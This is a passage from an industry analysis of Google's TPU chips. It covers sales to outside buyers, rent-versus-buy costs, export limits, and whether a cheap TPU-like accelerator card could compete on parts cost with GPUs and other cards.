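Kurian defines a TPU system as hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking, assembled as one unit. Deutscher reports that under Oracle's agreement, the TPUs in Oracle's data centres will exchange data over Google's copper and optical links, while Oracle's network will connect them to Oracle's databases and storage. A customer that owns its TPUs still depends on Google for the compiler that turns its models into programs.

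SemiAnalysis estimates that the 400,000 chips in Anthropic's order cost $25,000 each, which implies about $1.6 million for a finished rack of 64 Ironwoods. The order would fill 6,250 racks. This is an outside estimate for a very large order, and a trading firm that wanted ten racks would probably pay more per chip.

By the same firm's figures, Anthropic pays $1.60 per chip-hour in rent, while an owner pays about $0.64 per chip-hour in costs besides the chip. An owner therefore saves roughly $0.96 for every hour of use, and recovers the $25,000 purchase price after about 26,000 hours, or three years of continuous running.

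| Years of continuous use | Renting one Ironwood | Buying and running one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $28,000 | $36,200 |
| 3 | $42,000 | $41,800 |
| 5 | $70,100 | $53,000 |

Over five years, buying is about 24% cheaper than renting. But the rent and the running costs come from estimates made ten months apart, and a modest error in either would move the break-even point by a year or more. A buyer also needs the money and a suitable building up front. Renting is safer for a company that doubts it can keep the chips in use for three years, if its contract lets it stop paying.

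### Why some cloud operators refused

The week Google announced direct sales, executives from three leading neoclouds told The Information that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon. "We bleed green at Lambda," said its finance chief, Chuck Fisher, referring to Nvidia's corporate colour. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius said that Nvidia accounts for 99% of the demand his company sees, and that the few people who ask about TPUs are often former Google employees. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave pointed out that the biggest TPU users, including Google, are also among the biggest buyers of GPUs.

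Nvidia is the main supplier to all three companies and an important investor in them, and it also rents GPUs back from some of them. When GPUs are scarce, operators have another good reason to stay on friendly terms with Nvidia, because it decides who gets them first. None of the three mentioned pressure from Nvidia, but they were unlikely to do so at a public event. Their ties to Nvidia make such pressure plausible, but there is no direct evidence of it.

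Customer demand is a better-supported explanation, but the 99% figure probably exaggerates Nvidia's lead, because companies that want TPUs already know to go to Google and have little reason to ask Nebius. Robbins argued that even if Nvidia's share of the market fell from 99% to 90%, concentrating on the 90% would still make sense. That argument leaves out competition between operators. Many compete for GPU customers, so one of the few that offered TPUs might fill its data centre from the remaining 10%.

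Software helps to explain why demand was so low. Former Google employees already know how to program TPUs, which would explain why they were the ones asking. The executives also spoke six months before Google released its new PyTorch software. If software was the main obstacle, neoclouds should see more interest in TPUs during 2027. Boroditsky expected tools that work across several kinds of chip to give TPUs a larger role eventually.

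Oracle's decision suggests that close ties to Nvidia don't prevent a company from adopting TPUs, since Oracle also runs very large numbers of GPUs. But Oracle is big enough to risk annoying Nvidia, and it is diversifying its suppliers. Deutscher reports that Oracle will also install accelerators from the start-up Cerebras and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. A smaller company that depends on Nvidia for both chips and investment has much less freedom to buy from its competitors.

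### Why sell to competitors?

Pichai told investors that selling TPUs brings economies of scale through larger volumes, and income that helps Google invest in the next generation. Sales also let Google win customers it can't win with rental alone because they want the chips in their own buildings. These include trading firms in particular, which presumably prefer to keep their data and methods in-house.

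Spreading design costs over more chips probably accounts for little of the economies of scale. In the earlier example of a custom chip, design and compiler staff cost $1.1 billion, or $1,100 a chip over a million chips. Selling another million would save $550 a chip, about 2% of SemiAnalysis's $25,000 price. Larger orders may help more by strengthening Google's bargaining position with suppliers of memory and manufacturing capacity, both of which Nvidia buys in huge quantities.

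Selling TPUs to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta is risky for Google because cheaper computing power helps them build models that compete with its own Gemini. But if Google refused, they could buy GPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips instead. Google would lose the income, and Nvidia would probably gain some of it. Google also owns shares in Anthropic, so it benefits if that company does well.

This argument is weaker when accelerators are scarce, because a competitor that can't get a TPU may not find a GPU either. Google is short of computing power itself, even while it sells TPUs. Constellation Research reports that Google planned to rent more capacity from other companies in the third quarter while it built up its own, and NetEase reports a further expansion in the fourth, which will reduce the cloud division's profit margin.

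Whether that makes sense depends on whether Google is short of chips or of buildings and electricity. If it lacks chips, every TPU it sells leaves its own researchers or cloud customers with one fewer, but if the shortage is of buildings and electricity, it can sell a chip to a company that has both and lose very little. SemiAnalysis considered power the main limit in 2025, which supports selling. However, Pichai still talks of dividing up the TPUs themselves, with Google's own frontier models first, so chips may be scarce as well. In that case, buyers have to accept that Google's own needs come first.

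### Selling abroad

US export rules apply to TPUs as they do to GPUs. The Commerce Department scores each chip by multiplying its peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Under rules dating from 2023, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China and certain other countries, and for sale to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Ironwood has a peak rate of 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 36,800.

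In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider export licences for China case by case, but only for chips with a total processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. Ironwood exceeds both limits. The US government has changed its licensing policy several times, so sellers have to check the rules for each shipment.

Renting differs from buying because the provider keeps the chip, and export rules have generally not treated remote use as an export. *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a reported five-year agreement that would give Tencent, a Chinese company, access to about 100,000 accelerators in Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia. Google also keeps control of a TPU it rents out, whereas a buyer could resell it or move it to another country.

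## Could an accelerator like the TPU be sold as a cheap card?

A company could probably make a small TPU-like card and sell it for less than $1,000, but Google has little reason to sell its current TPUs that cheaply. At the memory prices forecast for 2027, the parts for a card with as much memory as Ironwood would cost roughly $9,000 to $14,000, and Google can earn more than that by renting the chip out. Several companies have sold smaller or simpler accelerator cards, but these have mostly stayed in narrow uses, partly because gaming GPUs can do the same work with better software.

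### The first TPU as a card

The first TPU was modest hardware. Jouppi and colleagues put it on a card that connected through PCIe, the standard slot for graphics cards, so that Google could add it to servers it already owned. Its rated power of 75 watts is the most a standard slot supplies, so a card like this needs no separate power cable. It carried 8 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, and the chip was at most half the size of Google's Haswell CPUs.

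The same card would be of little use for today's language models. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would just fit in its memory, but the chip would have to read all 7 gigabytes to generate each token. At 34 gigabytes a second, it could generate about five tokens a second, using less than 0.1% of its peak arithmetic rate. Actual performance would be lower, because the chip has no good way to compute attention.

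### What changed

Ironwood has 24 times as much memory as the first TPU and reads it about 220 times as fast. Much of that growth is recent. According to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*, Ironwood has twice the memory of the 2023 TPU v5p and 2.7 times the bandwidth.

The speed comes from HBM, which connects to the processor through thousands of connections too fine for an ordinary circuit board. Manufacturers therefore mount the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer that carries the wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Wccftech reports that Google needs more packaging capacity before it can supply many outside customers.

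Power consumption has grown too. XPU.pub infers that each Ironwood needs about 1 kilowatt, because Google says 9,216 liquid-cooled chips need nearly 10 megawatts. That is 13 times the rating of the first card and well above the 575 watts of Nvidia's largest gaming GPU, the RTX 5090. Patel and colleagues describe valves that adjust the flow of coolant to match each chip's workload, and a separate cold plate for the power circuits on the back of the board. Few offices could run such a system. But Google's 2021 inference chip, the TPU v4i, didn't use liquid cooling, according to The Chip Letter's *TPU Mania*.

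A single card would also waste much of what Google's customers pay for. An Ironwood board holds four chips. Each chip has four connectors for cables to other TPUs and one for the host computer, which sits in a separate tray. A chip on its own card would leave the four TPU connectors unused. It also couldn't hold a model such as Qwen3.5, which takes up 397 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight.

Google has already tried to save money on memory by giving Trillium two stacks of HBM, while Nvidia's H100 has five. Patel and colleagues think Trillium offers excellent value to engineers who can divide a model well among many chips, but that novices find it painful to use. Buyers of a cheap card are more likely to be novices.

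### What the parts would cost

No one has published a full parts list for Ironwood, but Nvidia's B200 is a reasonable substitute because it has the same amount of HBM and nearly the same peak rate. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the memory costs $2,900 and the packaging $1,100, while the processor accounts for less than 15% of the total. An analyst at Raymond James, cited by Tom's Hardware, gave a similar total of about $6,000.

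These figures use outdated memory prices. The next table lists more recent ones. GDDR, the memory on graphics cards, is slower than HBM but needs no advanced packaging.

| Memory | Dollars per gigabyte | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | 2.80 | Market price, October 2025 |
| GDDR6 | 8.40 | Market price, September 2026 |
| GDDR7, 2-gigabyte chips | about 10 | Reported cost to makers of graphics cards |
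| GDDR7, 3-gigabyte chips | 20–23 | Reported cost to makers of graphics cards |
| HBM3E | 14–17 | Range behind the B200 estimate |
| HBM4 | 24–44 | Forecast for 2027 |

The GDDR6 prices come from TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s DLSS 5 Could Boost Graphics DRAM Demand* (2026) and the GDDR7 prices from HotHardware's *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs Reportedly Reach Partners*. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the HBM4 forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. HBM prices have risen later than other memory prices because suppliers set them once a year. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) reports that ordinary server memory overtook HBM in revenue per wafer early in 2026, which gives suppliers a reason to charge much more for HBM in 2027. A company that starts making cards now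 would pay the new prices.

The small card in the next table is a hypothetical design with 32 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory and a bandwidth of 512 gigabytes a second. Its processor measures 300 square millimetres, a little less than the upper limit for the first TPU, but is made on a 5-nanometre process. Epoch AI puts the price of a 5-nanometre wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, at about $17,500. Roughly 197 of these chips fit on a wafer, and if 80% of them work, each working chip costs about $110.

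| Part | Full TPU, HBM at $15 per GB | Full TPU, HBM at $24–44 per GB | Small card, GDDR6 at $8.40 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | $870 | $870 | $110 |
| Memory | $2,880 | $4,610–8,450 | $270 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | $1,100 | $30 |
| Parts lost in failed packages | $940 | $1,370–2,330 | – |
| Board, assembly and testing | $600 | $600 | $100 |
| Cooling | $200 | $200 | $40 |
| **Total** | **$6,590** | **$8,750–13,550** | **$550** |
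| Price at a 30% gross margin | $9,410 | $12,500–19,360 | $790 |
| Price at a 75% gross margin | $26,400 | $35,000–54,200 | $2,200 |

Failed packages matter to the cost because a fault during packaging ruins the processor and all the memory attached to it. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of packages work, and the table uses 80%. The costs of cooling and of the small card's packaging and board are assumptions. One of the two margins is Morgan Stanley's estimate for Google's sales of TPU systems, reported by IEEE ComSoc, and the other is roughly what Nvidia earns. The totals leave out Broadcom's margin, shipping, retail and warranties, so real prices would be higher.

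The processor is a small part of the cost in both designs, so a cheaper design partner wouldn't lower the price of the full TPU much. Jon Peddie Research reports that MediaTek, which works on lower-cost TPUs, charges 20–30% less than other partners. Even if Google saved 30% on everything except the memory and the failed packages, the full card would be only about $830 cheaper.

Higher memory prices have also made the small card more expensive to build. At the October 2025 price of GDDR6, the parts would have cost about $370 instead of $550.

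A new manufacturer might also struggle to buy memory at any price. Han's *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (2026) describes contracts of three to five years, mainly with large AI companies and cloud providers. Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) reports that industry sources expect the leading manufacturers' supply to fall by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. EconoTimes' quarterly forecasts together imply that ordinary DRAM prices will rise a further 8% to 31% during 2027.

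### Which models each card could run

The memory's capacity limits which models a card can hold, and its bandwidth limits how fast the card can write:

**most tokens per second for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token**

The table applies this to models with 4-bit weights. It includes the RTX 5090, which has a bandwidth of about 1,790 gigabytes a second and, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, 32 gigabytes of GDDR7. The last row is a mixture-of-experts model.

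| Model | Space for weights | Small card | RTX 5090 | Full TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 4 GB | 128 | 448 | 1,850 |
| 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 33 | 115 | 477 |
| 100 billion | 50 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | 148 |
| 300 billion | 150 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit | 49 |
| 50 billion, 3 billion used per token | 25 GB | 341 | 1,190 | 4,930 |

Real speeds would be lower, especially in the last row, where steps other than reading weights would take most of the time. The KV cache also needs memory. Even so, the small card could run a model of 31 billion weights and generate text faster than most people read.

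The small card would hardly use its matrix unit for this. Writing 33 tokens a second with 31 billion weights takes about 2 trillion operations a second, or 2% of the first TPU's peak. A TPU-like card would therefore write an answer for one person no faster than any other card with the same memory. The matrix unit would help with long prompts, where the chip processes many tokens at once. A prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 500 trillion operations on this model, or just over five seconds at the first TPU's peak rate. The matrix unit would also help if several people in a small office shared one card.

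Six small cards have 192 gigabytes between them, as much as a full TPU, and their parts cost only $3,300, but it is hard to make them work together. The simplest method gives each card a sixth of the layers, so only one card is reading weights at any moment. The 300-billion-weight model would then produce at most 3.4 tokens a second. If all six cards worked on every layer together, the limit would rise to 20, but they would have to exchange results several times per layer through the host's PCIe slots. Fast links between the cards would solve this but make them more expensive.

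### The rent that a sale gives up

SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic pays $1.60 an hour to rent each chip, or about $14,000 a year. Electricity, buildings and other upkeep cost about $0.64 an hour, which leaves $8,400 a year towards the chip's purchase price and profit. Google would therefore earn more from renting out a chip for eight months than from selling it for $5,000.

The next table estimates what a working chip is worth to an owner who can rent it out for five years. It assumes a discount rate of 20% a year to allow for interest and the risk that better chips will push rents down.

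| Rent per hour | Income after running costs, per year | Value of five years' income |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | $8,400 | $25,200 |
| $1.20 | $4,900 | $14,700 |
| $0.80 | $1,400 | $4,200 |
| $0.64 | $0 | $0 |

The value at today's rent is almost the same as the $25,000 per chip that SemiAnalysis estimates large buyers pay. The match is partly luck, since a rate of 10% would give about $31,900, but it suggests that the sale price depends more on what the chip can earn than on what it costs to make. Morgan Stanley's forecast of $84 billion for 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 implies a similar price of about $26 a watt, or $26,000 for a chip that needs a kilowatt.

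This argument applies less strongly to the small card, which uses wafers but needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. A wafer yields about 158 small processors, and at a 30% margin the cards would earn a gross profit of about $37,000. The same wafer yields enough large dies for about 15 full TPUs, after allowing for failures. If Google earns 30% on a price of $25,000, those TPUs earn about $113,000. As long as wafers are scarce, Google would give up two-thirds of that profit by making small cards instead.

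If supply exceeded demand, rents would fall and idle chips would earn nothing, but a full TPU would still not be cheap to make. With HBM at $15 per gigabyte, its parts cost about $6,600. A manufacturer that expected to sell it for less would make fewer, so only existing chips would sell at very low prices.

Hobbyists have bought used Tesla P40s, the inference GPUs that Nvidia compared with the first TPU, for a few hundred dollars each and put them in ordinary computers. A retired Ironwood TPU would be much harder to reuse because it shares a board with three others, needs liquid cooling and depends on Google's compiler.

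### Accelerator cards that reached the market

The table lists cards and modules at their launch or list prices, which predate most of the rise in memory prices. Peak rates are for 8-bit arithmetic, except the Hailo-10H's, which is for 4-bit arithmetic.

| Product | Price | Memory | Peak rate (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Coral USB Accelerator (2019) | $75, later $60 | 8 MB on the chip | 4 |
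| Raspberry Pi AI HAT+ with Hailo-8 (2024) | $110 | On the chip only | 26 |
| Raspberry Pi AI HAT+ 2 with Hailo-10H (2026) | $130 | 8 GB | 40 |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole p150a (2025) | $1,299 | 32 GB of GDDR6 | about 700 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 (2024) | about $15,600 | 128 GB of HBM | 1,835 |
| GroqCard | about $20,000 | 230 MB on the chip | 750 |

Google has already sold a cheap TPU of sorts, Coral's Edge TPU, which uses about 2 watts and recognises objects in camera images. Google also sold it on small cards that fit inside a computer. It runs only 8-bit networks that a compiler has converted from TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for small devices. A network that fits in its 8 megabytes of memory runs quickly, but a language model with a billion 8-bit weights is 125 times too large. Many people bought Coral devices for home security cameras. Google then let the software fall behind, and its Python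 library officially supports only Python 3.6 to 3.9. Version 3.9 came out in 2020. Anyone considering a cheap card from Google would have reason to ask how long the company would support it.

Hailo, an Israeli company, sells chips for the same kind of work. Its partnership with Raspberry Pi, which makes very cheap small computers, gives it a ready market and a supported set of example programs. The Hailo-10H has its own memory and can run language models with a few billion weights. Hailo's limited software matters little for cameras, which run the same small network for years.

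Tenstorrent's p150a is the closest to the small card in the example, with the same memory capacity and bandwidth, plus fast links for joining several cards. Tenstorrent has open-sourced most of its software, so buyers can fix problems themselves. They often have to, because fewer models run on the card without extra work than on a GPU. The company sells these cards largely to developers and also licenses its designs to other chipmakers, so card sales don't have to cover the whole cost of the design.

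Intel's Gaudi 3 shows that a lower price than Nvidia's isn't enough to make an accelerator sell well. Intel sold it in sets of eight for $125,000, from which the price in the table is calculated, and later offered it as a 600-watt PCIe card. Intel missed its goal of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024 and blamed both the change from the previous generation and software that was hard to use. It then dropped plans to sell the successor, Falcon Shores.

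Groq's card was fast but had very little memory. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need more than 300 cards, which would cost about $6 million. In 2024 Groq largely stopped selling hardware and instead offered access to its chips over the internet, where many customers could share one large system. The card failed as a cheap way into AI because its design depends on hundreds of chips working together, which is also why the design later interested Nvidia.

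### Competing with gaming GPUs

Anyone selling a small accelerator has to compete with graphics cards, which contain tensor cores and run CUDA. Nvidia's chief executive has said the company spent more than $10 billion on its modern GPU designs, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over 50 million chips, $10 billion is $200 per chip. A newcomer can spend far less, but the example's small card earns only about $240 in gross profit. By the break-even formula, the newcomer would have to sell about 2.1 million cards to recover a design cost of $500 million, or 330,000 to recover $80 million, before paying for any software.

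The RTX 4090, a gaming GPU from 2022, shows how strong this competition is. It launched at $1,599 with 24 gigabytes of memory and a peak of about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Google's TPU v5e, announced a year later for data centres, has 16 gigabytes and a peak of 393 trillion. The gaming GPU also has more memory bandwidth. Even if Google had sold the v5e on a card, it could have struggled to find buyers who didn't want to link several together.

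Recent shortages have removed much of this advantage. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in 2025, but Windows Central found none at the retailer Newegg for less than $4,799.99. The table compares the card with other products, including Ironwood, whose price includes a share of the rack.

| Product and price | Dollars per gigabyte of memory | Dollars per gigabyte a second of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
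| RTX 5090 at $1,999 (launch) | 62 | 1.12 |
| RTX 5090 at $4,800 | 150 | 2.68 |
| Tenstorrent p150a at $1,299 (launch) | 41 | 2.54 |
| Small card at $790 (example) | 25 | 1.54 |
| Ironwood at $25,000 (estimate) | 130 | 3.38 |

At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offered more bandwidth for the money than the small card would. At the higher price, the small card looks much better, and even an Ironwood costs less per gigabyte. Memory costs can't explain the increase, because 32 gigabytes of GDDR7 in 2-gigabyte chips cost only about $320. Scarcity and strong demand probably account for most of it. A manufacturer that started designing a card today would be betting that gaming GPUs will still be expensive when the card is ready, probably in two or more years.

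Prices are rising at the lower end too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices rose 35% in three months. In the United States, the cheapest RTX 5050 went from $310 to $420 in one month, although the increase was much smaller in most other countries.

Nvidia also limits where people can use gaming cards. Since late 2017, the licence for its GeForce drivers has prohibited their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The restriction covers only the driver, but CUDA doesn't work without it. Cards in home or office computers aren't affected. A cloud company that uses RTX 5090s in a data centre breaks the licence, though some rental marketplaces offer GeForce cards anyway. When Nvidia introduced the rule, it said it did not intend to stop non-commercial research.

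The licence helps Nvidia charge different customers different prices for similar silicon. Its RTX PRO 6000, which it allows in data centres, uses the same chip design as the RTX 5090 and has three times the memory. It cost about $8,500 in 2025, more than four times the launch price of the gaming card. Google would also undercut its own cloud business if it sold cheap cards that worked well in groups, because some of its cloud customers would buy those instead of renting TPUs.

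### Who could sell a cheap card, and who should buy one

Cards for cameras and other small devices are already practical at $50 to $150. They need little memory, so the memory shortage affects them least, and their owners rarely need to run a new kind of model. Google could return to this market if it were willing to maintain the software for as long as the devices last.

A card for language models, with around 32 gigabytes of memory, is harder but possible. Its natural buyers are developers, small companies that can't send their data to a cloud, and people who use a model for many hours a day. Google charges $1.20 an hour for a TPU v5e, so the $790 card would cost the same as 27 days of continuous rental. Someone who needed it for an hour a day would take almost two years to spend that much on rental, and would do better to rent. The maker would need a memory contract, and either hundreds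 of thousands of buyers or another product to share the design cost. It would also need software that runs new models within days of their release. TorchTPU gives Google a better start on software than most newcomers have, but Google would still earn more from each wafer by making large TPUs.

Mixture-of-experts models may suit a different kind of card, with a lot of slower memory, because they store many weights but read only a few for each token. In October 2025 Intel announced Crescent Island, an air-cooled GPU of this kind with 160 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, the memory used in phones and laptops. In the same month Qualcomm announced the AI200, with up to 768 gigabytes of similar memory per card. This approach depends on ordinary memory being much cheaper than HBM. TrendForce (2025) reported that HBM3E had cost four to five times as much as server memory, but expected the ratio to fall to between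 one and two by the end of 2026. At those prices, avoiding HBM would still save the cost of advanced packaging, but much less on memory.
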